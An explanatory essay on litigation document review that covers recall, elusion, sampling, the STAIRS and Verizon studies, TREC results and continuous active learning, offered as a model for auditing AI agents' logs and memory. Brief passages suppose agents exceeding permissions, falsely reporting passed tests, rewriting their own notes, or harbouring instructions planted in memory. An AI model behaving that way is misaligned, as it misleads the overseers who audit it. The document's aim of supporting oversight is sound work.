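# Technology-assisted review in litigation as a precedent for auditing AI agents' logs and memory

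## What document review is and how its accuracy is measured

Technology-assisted review (TAR) is a method of searching document collections too large for people to read in full. People read and label a small part of the collection, software uses those labels to rank or classify the rest, and people then check a random sample to estimate how much the search missed. Litigants use TAR on collections that can contain millions of emails, and American courts have accepted it since a 2012 ruling, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*.

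TAR addresses the problem of having too many documents to read. The documents aren't hidden or encrypted, any one email takes a minute to read, and a person who knows the case can usually say whether it matters. But Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, call it typically infeasible to review every email of a single individual, let alone those of an organization's key staff. People who run AI agents now face much the same problem with their agents' logs and notes, which are plain text and open to anyone with access, but too numerous for any staff to read. Litigants have worked on the problem for longer, and faced opponents who had every reason to complain about missed documents.

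### Who searches and who asks

Discovery is the stage of a US civil suit in which each side can demand documents from the other. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, the requesting party serves a written request that describes each item or category it wants with "reasonable particularity". The producing party then has 30 days to respond or object. A document that falls within the request is called responsive. The producing party searches its own files and sorts the responsive documents from the others, a step lawyers call review. It then hands over the responsive documents, except any that are privileged, such as confidential advice from its lawyers.

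The producing party searches its own files, and it often has the least to gain from finding anything. The requesting party receives the documents produced but ordinarily does not see the discard pile, the documents that the review set aside as not responsive. It usually does not get to choose the search method either. Courts generally defer to the producing party's reasonable choice of method, according to The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023), a legal research institute's survey of court rulings. They do not defer if the choice is unreasonable or the production turns out to be deficient.

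As a formal check on the producing party's honesty, Rule 26(g) requires an attorney (or a party without one) to sign every discovery response after "a reasonable inquiry". For the disclosures that a party must make at the outset without waiting for a request, the signature certifies that they are complete and correct. For a response to a request for documents, it certifies that the response is consistent with the rules, serves no improper purpose and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome. The signer does not have to certify that this response is complete or that the search found everything. EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019), which more than 50 practitioners helped to draft, describes the standard as "reasonableness, not perfection". A court must still sanction a certification that breaks the rule without substantial justification, and a court that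 hears a motion to compel production must treat an evasive or incomplete response as a failure to respond.

How much inquiry is reasonable depends on the case. The second limit, proportionality, comes from Rule 26(b)(1), which confines discovery to material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. A judge weighs the importance of the issues, the amount of money in dispute, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the discovery would help to resolve the issues, and whether its burden outweighs its likely benefit. A dispute over $50,000 does not justify a million-dollar search, even if the search would certainly find more responsive documents. The present wording dates from December 2015. Before then, the rule set broad bounds with the phrase "reasonably calculated to lead to the discovery of admissible evidence", but the amendments deleted that phrase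 and brought the proportionality factors back into the debate over scope (Segal, 2017, *Proportionality and necessity under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)*).

Under the principle of proportionality, the law allows a party to stop searching before it has found every responsive document if further searching would cost more than it is worth. Applying that test sensibly requires an estimate of what remains unfound.

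### What agent logs and memory stores are

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with access to tools. It can search the web, run commands on a computer, edit files or send messages, and it reads the result before taking the next step. A transcript, or log, records one run. It contains the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the model's written reasoning if the operator keeps it. A memory store is text that the agent saves outside its weights (the numerical parameters set during training) and retrieves in later runs, such as a user's preferences or a note on how it got around an earlier error.

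An operator might audit the logs to check whether an agent exceeded its permissions or falsely reported that a test had passed, or to reconstruct an incident. An operator might also audit the agent's memory store, because its contents affect later runs. A false statement in the store, or an instruction planted there by an outsider, can keep doing harm long after the run that stored it. Emails under a legal duty of preservation are supposed to stay unchanged, but an agent can rewrite or delete its own notes, so an auditor who copies the store today may have a different text from the one that shaped last month's behaviour.

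The legal terms carry over fairly easily to audits. The auditor's question replaces the request for production, and a "responsive" entry is one that shows the behaviour in question. Sometimes, though, the auditor is also the operator, so there is no opposing party to object.

### Four measures and one collection

The measures used to evaluate a search come from information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search engines. Lawyers first encountered them through TAR and tend to associate them with it. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, call this a misconception because the same measures apply to any review, even one in which people read every page. Four of these measures matter here, and each is a simple fraction.

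- Recall = responsive documents found ÷ all responsive documents in the collection.
- Precision = responsive documents found ÷ all documents marked responsive.
- Prevalence = all responsive documents ÷ all documents in the collection. Lawyers also call it richness.
- Elusion = responsive documents in the discard pile ÷ all documents in the discard pile.

Suppose a company holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are responsive. Its search marks 6,250 documents as responsive. Of these, 5,000 are responsive and 1,250 are false alarms.

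| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 5,000 | 1,250 | 6,250 |
| Discard pile | 5,000 | 988,750 | 993,750 |
| Whole collection | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is 1%. Precision is 5,000 ÷ 6,250, or 80%. Recall is 5,000 ÷ 10,000, or 50%, so the search missed half of the documents the other side had asked for. Yet elusion is 5,000 ÷ 993,750, or about 0.5%.

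A lawyer who draws 400 documents at random from this discard pile should expect about two responsive ones, and roughly one time in eight she will find none. She could truthfully tell the court that 99.5% of the discard pile is non-responsive, but 99% of the collection was non-responsive before anyone searched it. Elusion would have been 1% if the search had found nothing, and about 0.1% if it had found 9,000 of the 10,000 responsive documents, a difference of only 0.9 percentage points.

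Elusion therefore means little until someone sets it beside prevalence. The link between the measures is

recall = F ÷ (F + e × D),

where F is the number of responsive documents found, e is elusion and D is the size of the discard pile. When nearly the whole collection ends up in the discard pile, this comes close to 1 − (elusion ÷ prevalence), which here is 1 − 0.5, or one half. Take instead a collection of the same size in which 100,000 documents are responsive, and a search that leaves 900,000 in the discard pile at the same elusion of 0.5%. It has missed 4,500 documents and its recall is 95.5%. The discard piles of the two searches look exactly alike.

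High accuracy and high precision are also poor evidence that a search found most of the relevant documents. The search in the table classified 99.4% of all documents correctly, but nearly all of those were irrelevant documents that it correctly excluded. Its 80% precision is useful to reviewers, because four in five of the documents they read are relevant, but precision doesn't account for the relevant documents that the search missed. Grossman and Cormack warn that searchers often mistake high precision for a sign of high recall.

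### Estimating from a sample

In a real case, the company knows only how many documents it marked and how many it discarded. To fill in the table's column of responsive documents, it would have to read everything. Instead, it draws a validation sample, a random selection of documents that people code, and generalizes from the results. Random means that every document had the same chance of being selected. A lawyer who picks out files that look interesting cannot generalize from them to the rest.

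The usual formula for the size of the sample is

n = z² p(1 − p) ÷ E².

Here p is the expected share, E is the acceptable margin of error, and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). When there is no estimate of p, statisticians use 0.5, which gives the largest n. At 95% confidence, a margin of 5 percentage points then requires 385 documents, 2 points requires 2,401, and 1 point requires 9,604, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the reading. The formula leaves out the size of the collection, which hardly matters when the collection is large. A sample of 2,401 documents works about as well for a hundred million documents as for a hundred thousand, which is a large part of the appeal of sampling when there is too much text to read in full.

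The result is a range called the confidence interval. Grossman and Cormack cite the standard example of an estimate that 30% of documents are relevant, plus or minus 3 points at 95% confidence, which gives an interval from 27% to 33%. (By the formula, this takes a sample of about 900 documents.) The 95% means that if someone drew 100 separate samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true figure.

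This works well for a share near 30%, but much less well for a share near 0.5%, which is typical of discard piles. Suppose the company draws 2,401 documents from its discard pile and finds 12 responsive ones. Its estimate of elusion is 0.5%, and the formula, solved for E, gives a margin of about 0.28 points. Across 993,750 documents, that means the company missed between about 2,200 and 7,800 responsive documents, and recall is between 39% and 70%. (With so few hits the formula is only an approximation; exact methods lower both ends of the recall range by a few points.) Even after reading 2,401 documents, the company cannot tell whether its search was poor or fairly respectable.

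The company could estimate recall more directly by collecting a random set of responsive documents and checking how many of them the search had found. But Grossman and Cormack point out that if one document in N is relevant, a reader must go through N random documents on average to find one. At a prevalence of 1%, the company would have to code about 38,500 documents to find 385 responsive ones.

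If a random sample of n documents from the discard pile contains no responsive document, the "rule of three" gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the true share of responsive documents in the pile. If the true share is p, the chance of drawing n documents without a hit is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. So 300 draws without a hit are compatible with an elusion of up to 1%. In the example, an elusion of 1% would mean more than 9,900 missed documents beside the 5,000 found, or a recall of about 33%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 draws without a hit, and recall is then at least 83%. Samples of this size are of almost no use to an auditor who fears one damaging entry in a million.

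A sample also supports conclusions only about the set of documents it came from. Lawyers often narrow a collection with search terms before running the software, and people then read what the software selects. Responsive documents can be lost at each stage, so end-to-end recall is the product of the recall at every stage. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if search terms, software and human readers each catch 70% of the responsive documents that reach them, the whole process catches 34%. At 85% each, it catches 61%. A party that samples only the software's discards can truthfully report high recall even if the search terms had already excluded a third of the responsive documents. Similarly, an auditor could carefully search the logs an operator kept and still miss relevant records that the operator didn't keep.

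Finally, somebody has to decide whether each sampled document is responsive, and competent people often disagree. A recall figure therefore estimates how much the search found of what one particular reader would have called responsive. Grossman and Cormack call "naked" recall and precision numbers "essentially meaningless" unless one knows how they were measured. That may be a little strong, but recall figures of 75% in one case and 80% in another do not show which search was better.

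Any search of this kind can be judged by the resources it used, the relevant documents it missed and the standard it had to meet. The resources include money, time and the number of documents that people had to read, including those in the validation sample. Recall or elusion is used to estimate what the search missed, and the estimate is reported with its confidence interval, the set of documents sampled and the person who coded the sample. In a US court, the standard is a reasonable inquiry in proportion to the case, sometimes with a recall figure that the parties have agreed on. An auditor of agent logs has no request for production or Rule 26 to start from, and would have to decide before the search begins how much it can acceptably miss.

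## How much human searchers and reviewers miss

Without software that learns from examples, a lawyer can search a large document collection for keywords or pay people to read all of it. In experiments, keyword searches missed most of the documents the lawyers wanted. The experiments on human review are harder to interpret because people who read the same documents disagreed about which were responsive.

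### The STAIRS test

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested STAIRS, an IBM program that stored the full text of documents and retrieved those containing the words a user specified. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, which a company had assembled to defend itself in a lawsuit. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) describes the case as a $237 million dispute between the City of San Francisco and the contractors who built the Bay Area Rapid Transit system. The test took place just after the parties settled, but the people who had run the defence did the searching.

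The two principal defence attorneys wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned each request into queries and sent copies of the results to the lawyer who had asked. The lawyer graded every document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searches as often as necessary. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the paralegals had found enough, meaning more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers had set 75% as the minimum they needed.

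Precision was easy to calculate because the lawyers had graded everything retrieved. For recall, the researchers had to estimate how many relevant documents nobody had retrieved. A typical request had only 100 to 200 relevant documents, and a random sample of the whole collection, drawn as a check, contained no missed documents. They therefore sampled where missed documents were likely to be. If a paralegal had searched for documents containing four terms, the researchers looked at documents containing some of the four but not all, which gave 14 non-overlapping groups. They also tried synonyms. They then sent random samples from these groups to the lawyers, who did not know that the documents came from outside their search results.

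The researchers scored 40 requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Across the 40, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%, with recall ranging from 2.8% to 78.7%. The search with the lowest recall retrieved only relevant documents but missed 97% of what the lawyer wanted.

Sampling error aside, these recall figures are upper limits, because the researchers did not count missed documents outside the groups they sampled. Blair and Maron thought they might not have located even half of what the searches had missed. If they located half, a search with a reported recall of 20% really had a recall of about 11%. The low recall was not clearly the paralegals' fault. A lawyer who repeated five of the searches at the terminal averaged 15.2% recall, against 10.7% for the paralegals, but with only five searches the difference was not statistically significant.

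### Why keywords failed

One request concerned an accident, and the paralegals sensibly searched for "accident" together with several proper names. But people involved in it, and perhaps at fault, had called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Others had described the technical cause without mentioning the accident or anyone's name. In another search, the researchers found that documents about "trap correction" also called it "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and, in a city where engineers had tested it, the "air truck". They spent more than 40 hours on this one search and stopped only because they ran out of time.

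In broader searches, some single terms retrieved more than 10,000 documents, so the paralegals added terms to get a manageable number, and every added term excluded some relevant documents. For a query to retrieve a document, the searcher must think of each term and the document must contain it. Blair and Maron calculate that if each of these events has a 70% chance and all are independent, a query with five terms retrieves a given relevant document with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. The calculation explains why a long query can return excellent documents but very few of them, though it overstates the problem because related words tend to occur together and the lawyers pooled the results of many queries.

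The lawyers saw only those excellent documents, which must have looked like the results of a good search. Blair, quoting the early text-retrieval researcher Don Swanson, uses "fallacy of abundance" for the mistake of thinking that little remains hidden because so much has turned up.

Someone who searches agent logs for "bypass" or "unauthorized" could easily make the same mistake. An agent that got around a restriction may have described what it did as a workaround, or recorded only the commands it ran.

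### Salton's objection

Gerard Salton, whose earlier experiments had favoured automatic text search, argued in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986) that a recall of 20% with a precision of about 75% was typical of working systems and even rather good. He mainly compared STAIRS with Medlars, a search service for medical literature in which experts had indexed more than 700,000 documents by hand. Narrow Medlars searches had about 80% precision and 19% recall, much like STAIRS. Broad ones reached 89% recall at 20% precision, but the user then had to look through 500 to 600 documents. On this view, the lawyers got the usual result for narrow searches and could have broadened them if they were willing to read more.

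Salton also pointed out that Blair and Maron had not compared STAIRS with any other method, so they had no basis for preferring subject terms assigned by human indexers. In a test on 44,000 titles and abstracts from a NASA database, searches of the natural text had found 78% of the relevant items, while searches of human-assigned terms had found 56%.

Salton was right that the test could not show that human indexing is superior. But he offered no other estimate of the lawyers' recall, and he accepted that lawyers need more than 20%. Telling them to broaden their searches doesn't help much, because they already believed their recall was above 75%. Blair points out that in recall studies generally, an evaluator who looks less hard for missed documents will report higher recall, and Salton's comparisons share this weakness.

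The 20% figure comes from two lawyers searching one collection with a program that matched exact words, so it is not a reliable estimate of the recall of keyword search in general. The finding about confidence is harder to dismiss. The lawyers knew the case thoroughly and could search as often as they liked, but they could not tell from the documents they had found how many they had missed.

### Reading everything

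If word searches miss so much, a party with enough money might have people read every document instead. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) studied one such review in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*. The US Department of Justice had requested documents for its antitrust investigation of Verizon's purchase of the telephone company MCI. For about four months, 225 attorneys worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, to review 1.6 million items. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 per document, and Verizon produced 176,440 items.

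About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each reviewed the same random sample of 5,000 documents without knowing the original decisions. The original attorneys had marked 488 as responsive, while Team A marked 1,209 and Team B marked 1,438.

Team A agreed with the original review on 76% of the documents and Team B on 72%. Both rates are lower than the 90% that a reviewer would have reached by calling every document non-responsive. Researchers therefore often use overlap, also called the Jaccard index, which leaves out the many documents that both reviewers call non-responsive. It is the number of documents that both call responsive divided by the number that at least one does. The original review and Team A both marked 238 documents responsive, and at least one of them marked 1,459, so their overlap was 0.163. The original review's overlap with Team B was 0.158. The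 two new teams had a somewhat higher overlap with each other, at 0.281.

Some of this disagreement arose because Team A marked many documents that the original review had not. Even if Team A had also marked all 488 that the review had marked, the overlap could not have exceeded 0.40. Team A actually marked fewer than half of those 488.

Roitblat and colleagues also ran two commercial classification systems over 1.8 million documents from the same matter. The systems found 46% and 53% of the documents that the original attorneys had marked, against 49% and 54% for the human teams on the sample, and they marked fewer of the others. The researchers concluded that software agreed with the original review at least as well as a second human review did. That is a claim about agreement with tired attorneys, and it leaves open who was right. (A 2011 comparison of software with human review made a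 stronger claim.)

### What disagreement does to measured recall

Suppose two careful readers each mark 100 documents in the same collection, and 50 of these are the same. Their overlap is 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. Now suppose that a program reproduces the first reader's decisions without a single error. If the first reader scores it, its recall is 100%. If the second reader scores it, its recall is 50% and so is its precision, although the program has not changed. When both readers mark equally many documents, the relationship is

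measured recall = 2J ÷ (1 + J),

where J is their overlap.

*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) collected overlaps from earlier studies while examining a similar disagreement in a recent test of generative AI. Two of the overlaps come from a 2012 study of professional assessors by Webber, Chandar and Carterette. The others come from Cormack and Grossman's 2017 study, in which a state archivist judged the same documents twice. The last column uses the formula to score a perfect copy of one set of judgments against the other, assuming both sets contain the same number of marked documents.

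| Judgments compared | Overlap | Measured recall of a perfect copy |
|---|---|---|
| Primary assessor and assessor A | 0.295 | 46% |
| Primary assessor and assessor B | 0.350 | 52% |
| Archivist, twice: public records | 0.602 | 75% |
| Archivist, twice: restricted records | 0.642 | 78% |
| Archivist, twice: documents under legal hold | 0.806 | 89% |

A program's recall can exceed these percentages if it marks more documents, with some loss of precision. But the percentages are low enough to affect how one interprets a recall figure. A program that perfectly copied the archivist's first judgments on public records would appear to have missed a quarter of those records when scored against his second judgments.

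Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, similarly estimate that if one expert read an entire collection and a second expert scored the result, the first would achieve about 65% recall and 65% precision. A majority vote of three experts might reach about 75% on both, because one reader's mistakes or unusual judgments are less likely to decide the outcome. An auditor who demands 95% recall from a program that reads agent logs, with a single person scoring its results, may be asking for more agreement than two competent people would reach.

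All of these calculations treat somebody's relevance decisions as correct, but nobody's decisions are infallible. Roitblat and colleagues calculated recall against the original review but said they did not know which documents were truly relevant. Grossman and Cormack call it a "convenient fiction" that every document either is or is not relevant. Recall can still show which of two methods did better if the same person judges both on the same collection. That person should not know what either method decided. Grossman and Cormack compare assessors who know those decisions to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from questioners who knew the answers.

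### How much of the disagreement is carelessness

On a less sceptical view, most documents have a right answer, and many reviewers get it wrong because they are tired, hurried or badly briefed. The Verizon review fits this description fairly well. Roitblat and colleagues say that few if any of the 225 attorneys began with detailed knowledge of the business issues, and that the long hours almost certainly caused inattention.

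They also report evidence from the 2008 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research programme sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Volunteers, mostly law students, judged 13,339 documents for one of its legal search tasks. The competing teams appealed 966 of these judgments to a senior lawyer, who reversed about 80% of them. Many of the disputed judgments were therefore poor, but the 80% figure can't be applied to all disagreements, because the teams chose which judgments to appeal and had an interest in winning.

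Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020), in *Humans Against the Machines*, defend human review on similar grounds. They call the original Verizon review a poor benchmark and would prefer the judgment of a small team of knowledgeable attorneys. Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and co-author of the Verizon study, had settled the 1,487 disagreements between Teams A and B. Measured against the resulting decisions, recall was 77.1% for Team A and 83.6% for Team B.

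Those figures overstate how well the teams did, because the litigator saw only the documents on which they disagreed. The 580 documents that both teams had marked responsive were counted as responsive without his or her review. They made up 61% of the final 955, so neither team could have scored below that. Responsive documents that both teams missed did not count against either. By the same benchmark, the original review had marked only 216 of the 955, or 23%. Either the attorneys in that review missed most of the responsive documents, or they had a much narrower idea of what the Department of Justice wanted. We can't tell which from the counts.

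Better supervision would probably remove much of the disagreement. The archivist agreed with himself far more than separate reviewers agreed with one another, and the STAIRS lawyers were even more consistent. Blair reports that when the lawyers graded the same documents again, they sometimes lowered a grade but never switched a document between relevant and irrelevant. Barnett and Godjevac (2011) compared seven groups of reviewers on one dataset and found low agreement and no clearly best group. They recommended statistical quality control, which can catch a reviewer whose attention has lapsed.

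They are less useful when two attentive reviewers understand the request differently. The senior lawyers who settled the 2008 appeals wrote that lawyers define responsiveness more broadly or narrowly depending on the opponent, the risk of producing a document and how much they know about the case so far. Someone has to choose the definition and write it down before the review starts. The same goes for agent logs, where two careful auditors can read the same entry and disagree about whether an agent exceeded its permissions by opening a file that nobody had told it to leave alone.

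## How review software learns, and how it compared with human review

Review software learns what counts as responsive from documents that people have coded, by finding the words that separate the responsive ones from the rest. If the person who coded the examples misunderstood the request, the software will repeat that mistake across the whole collection.

Review software is trained in one of two ways. In the older approach, people train the software first and then use it to sort the collection. In the newer one, training continues throughout the review. Vendors have sold these as "TAR 1.0" and "TAR 2.0". Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) call them two-phase and one-phase review in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*.

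### Training first, sorting afterwards

In a typical two-phase review, a lawyer draws a random sample called the control set and codes it. The software never trains on these documents, so the lawyer can use them as a test. The lawyer also codes a seed set, the first documents the software learns from. The software fits a model to the seed set, and the lawyer compares the model's scores with the coding of the control set. People then code more training documents until further coding stops improving the results, a point vendors call stabilization. The lawyer then chooses a cutoff score. People read the documents that score above it, and the rest go into the discard pile unread.

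Suppose the control set contains 100 responsive documents, and 80 of them score above 0.4. With a cutoff of 0.4, estimated recall is 80%, give or take 8 points. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2 might capture 92 of the 100, but it might also double the number of documents people have to read. If 1% of all documents are responsive, the lawyer has to code about 10,000 documents to find those 100, and none of that work trains the software.

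Two-phase methods differ in who picks the training documents. In simple passive learning, people pick them, at random or with search terms. In simple active learning, the software picks them after the seed set, usually choosing those whose classification is least certain because another obvious example would add little. In both, the software stops learning when the second phase begins, so the thousands of coding decisions people make after that don't improve the ranking. The division can still save money, because a senior lawyer can do the training and leave most of the reading to cheaper reviewers. Lewis and colleagues say two-phase review is preferable when the cost per document varies in this way.

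### Continuous active learning

Grossman and Cormack developed the best-known one-phase method, continuous active learning (CAL), and they openly advocate it. It works as a loop:

1. The software turns every document into a list of numbers, one for each word. A word typically gets a higher number if it is frequent in that document and rare in the rest of the collection.
2. The reviewer supplies at least one responsive document, often from an ordinary keyword search. The keywords only help to find an example, and they exclude nothing from the review.
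3. The software fits a classifier to all the documents coded so far.
4. It scores the unread documents and offers the reviewer those with the highest scores.
5. The reviewer codes them, and the software returns to step 3 with the new decisions included.

A common classifier is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a document is responsive as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

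Each x is the number for one word, each w is the weight the software has learned for that word, and b is a starting value. If b is −4 and the words "prepay" and "swap" add 3 and 2 in an email, then s is 1 and p is 73%. If an email has neither word and no other word that matters, p is about 2%.

The weights change as the review proceeds. If the first responsive emails about "prepay" deals also mention a project name, that name gains weight, and the next ranking can bring up emails that use the name but never mention "prepay". The paralegals in the STAIRS test had to think of such words themselves. CAL can still miss a group of documents that shares no telling words with anything the reviewer has found.

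Implementations refit at different intervals. Lewis and colleagues refitted after each batch of 200 documents in their experiments, while Cormack and Grossman refitted after every decision in their 2026 test. Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026) write in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* that a reviewer can keep reading from the old ranking until the new one is ready. By the end of the review, a person has read every document that the party will produce.

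That last feature becomes a burden when there are many responsive documents. A party with 100,000 of them has to read at least 80,000 documents to reach 80% recall. Scalable continuous active learning (S-CAL) avoids this by training on a fixed number of coded documents, which was 2,000 in Cormack and Grossman's 2026 test. The reviewer codes a weighted sample, in which each coded document stands for a known number of others. If people code one in 50 documents from part of the ranking and find six responsive ones, the software estimates that part contains about 300.

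Adding up these counts gives an estimated gain curve, which shows how many responsive documents a party would find by going down the ranking to any given depth. The party can use the curve to choose a cutoff beyond which too few documents would be responsive. But the curve is based on people's coding of the 2,000 documents, so if they misread the request, its estimate of recall will contain the same mistake. Unless the party pays for another review, it will hand over many documents that nobody on its side has read.

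### The TREC 2009 exercise

The main early evidence that such software could compete with people came from the legal track of TREC, the government-sponsored research programme that had seen many of its 2008 judgments overturned on appeal. In 2009, eleven teams searched emails that federal energy regulators had collected from Enron after the energy company failed. The collection contained 569,034 emails, or 836,165 documents with attachments counted separately. The organizers wrote a mock complaint and seven requests for documents. Cormack and Grossman put the share of responsive documents at 0.3% to 1.5%, depending on the request, with a median of 0.6%.

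For each request, a senior lawyer called the topic authority answered the teams' questions about what counted as responsive. The teams could use any mixture of software and human reading. After the teams submitted their results, first-pass reviewers from outside the teams coded a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. These reviewers were mostly volunteer law students for four of the requests and lawyers from document-review companies for the other three. The teams could appeal any coding they disagreed with, and the topic authority's ruling was final. If nobody appealed, the first-pass coding stood.

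The organizers used the first-pass coding only to score the teams. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, also treated it as a sample of manual review. They scored the first-pass reviewers against the final, adjudicated decisions, as if these reviewers had read the whole collection, and compared their scores with those of five of the software-assisted reviews.

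| Subject of the request | Team | Documents people read | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" commodity deals | Waterloo | 6,145 | 77.8% | 91.2% |
| Deals under accounting rule FAS 140 | Waterloo | 12,646 | 67.3% | 88.4% |
| Financial forecasts | Waterloo | 4,369 | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Destruction or retention of documents | H5 | 20,000 | 76.2% | 84.4% |
| Fantasy football and gambling | Waterloo | 34,446 | 76.1% | 90.7% |
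| Average | | 15,521 | 76.7% | 84.7% |

The manual reviewers averaged 59% recall and 32% precision, so about two in three of the documents they marked as relevant were not relevant by the final standard. Their difference from the software-assisted teams was statistically significant for precision but not for recall. Those teams read about 2% of the collection for each request.

The two teams worked differently. Cormack's team at the University of Waterloo searched and coded about 12,500 documents by hand over its four requests, at about 22 seconds each. It used the results to train a program built to filter spam, then coded about 50,000 documents in the order the program suggested, at about three seconds each. The work took 118 hours in all. H5, a commercial firm, refined its definition of relevance in detail and then built many narrow queries, each of which might catch only a few documents.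 It did not disclose its hours. Neither team followed the routine of control set, stabilization and cutoff that many vendors sold at the time, and Grossman and Cormack later cautioned that the results cannot be used to judge methods unlike the two they tested.

### Was the comparison fair?

William Webber, a researcher in information retrieval, responded to the article that same year with a paper called "Re-examining the Effectiveness of Manual Review", which he presented at a workshop in Beijing. Durusau (2011), in *How accurate can manual review be?*, quotes a post in which Webber credits the article with inspiring his paper. There are good reasons to re-examine the manual side of the comparison in particular.

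Grossman and Cormack compared typical manual reviewers with the most consistently effective software-assisted teams. The eleven teams had completed 24 reviews, and the study used five. Fifteen of the 24 had F1 scores between 2% and 43%. (F1 combines recall R and precision P in one number, 2PR ÷ (P + R), which is high only if both are high.) The manual reviewers averaged 36% on the same measure, so many software-assisted reviews did no better, and some did far worse. The study still supports the claim in its title that software-assisted review *can* be more effective, but it gave little assurance to a lawyer who bought some other product in 2011.

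The topic authority, the lawyer who advised the teams while they searched, also decided the appeals, so a team could ask the final judge what counted as relevant. The first-pass reviewers had only that lawyer's written guidelines. Some of the gap may therefore come from better instructions, which a party could also give to human reviewers.

The effect of the appeals is harder to assess. First-pass coding stood unless a team challenged it, which favoured the manual reviewers. But, as in 2008, the teams chose what to appeal and had little reason to challenge mistakes that had helped them. Grossman and Cormack assume that the teams appealed diligently.

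These objections don't affect the saving in effort, because the teams did read very little. They also don't change the finding on recall, because the study never showed a reliable difference there. They could explain a good part of the precision gap, but at more than 50 points it is probably too large for them to explain entirely. Software was also more precise in the Verizon study, at 27% and 29% for the two systems compared with 20% and 18% for the human teams.

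### CAL against the older methods

A lawyer persuaded by the 2011 study still had to choose a training method. Cormack and Grossman (2014) compared CAL with simple passive and simple active learning on eight review tasks, four from TREC and four from legal matters on which they had worked. To simulate the reviewer, their program looked up a person's earlier decision whenever a method needed a document coded, so all three methods got the same answer for any given document.

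CAL had the highest recall for a given amount of reading. Simple active learning could match it with the right settings, but only at one level of effort. To match CAL, a lawyer would have to know in advance how long to train the software, which depends on a collection nobody has read yet. Simple passive learning did much worse than either. Low prevalence explains part of this when people pick the training documents at random. At the TREC median of 0.6%, a thousand documents give the software only about six responsive ones to learn from.

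Fatigue and changes of mind don't affect a simulated reviewer's judgments, so the experiment compared training methods under better conditions than a real review offers. The researchers were also testing their own method, although they published the software so that others could repeat the experiment.

Later tests mostly support the result. In 2015, Cormack and Grossman introduced AutoTAR, a version of CAL that has no settings to adjust and can start from a single responsive document or a fragment of relevant text. It became the baseline for TREC's Total Recall track in 2015 and 2016, where other teams competed against it on 97 topics, using collections that included governors' emails and hospital records. Some teams beat it on some topics at some levels of effort, but none had consistently higher recall for the same effort, even those that added keyword searches and human judgment. This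 is better evidence than the 2014 experiment because rival teams were trying to beat AutoTAR, though Grossman and Cormack also helped write the track's reports.

The 2017 study of a state archivist, discussed in the previous section, also compared software with manual review. The archivist had read 401,960 emails from a Virginia governor's administration. Cormack and Grossman ran CAL on the same emails, using his old decisions as the reviewer's answers. He then rejudged a sample of the emails on which he and CAL disagreed, without knowing either decision, and later settled the cases where his two judgments differed. Measured against his final decisions, his original review had recall of 89% to 97% across the three classifications, and CAL had 90% to 96%. His precision was 75% to 91%, and CAL's was 80% to 96%. Because he rejudged only disagreements, emails that both had missed probably did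 not count against either, so both sets of recall figures are likely to be somewhat high. CAL had similar recall and better precision with much less reading, which is also what the 2011 study showed after allowing for the objections to it.

Critics also worried that the software might find the typical responsive documents and overlook an unusual kind. Cormack and Grossman tested this in 2015 by dividing responsive documents into file types and sub-topics. CAL found some kinds later than others, but by the time it had found nearly all the responsive documents, it had found nearly all of each kind. TREC's 2016 results were consistent with this. However, a reviewer who stops early may well miss the kinds that CAL finds late.

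CAL is not always the cheapest choice. Lewis and colleagues found that one-phase review is typically cheapest when every document costs the same to read, but not when costs differ. In 2026, Cormack and Grossman tested CAL and S-CAL against a generative AI tool and found that both were still competitive.

### Deciding when to stop

A CAL review can continue until someone has read the entire collection. But responsive documents become scarcer further down the ranking, and at some point another day of reading is no longer worthwhile. The reviewer has to recognize that point without knowing how many responsive documents are left.

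The simplest stopping rules use only the progress of the review. Grossman and Cormack recommend stopping once the reviewer has coded at least 1,000 more documents as non-responsive than as responsive. Early in the review, most of the documents offered are responsive, so the review continues. When those run out, the non-responsive documents accumulate until the threshold is reached. A more elaborate rule, the knee method, is based on finding a sharp bend in the gain curve, where new responsive documents become rare. The simple rule worked about as well as the knee method at TREC in 2016. This surprised the simple rule's inventors, who called for more research.

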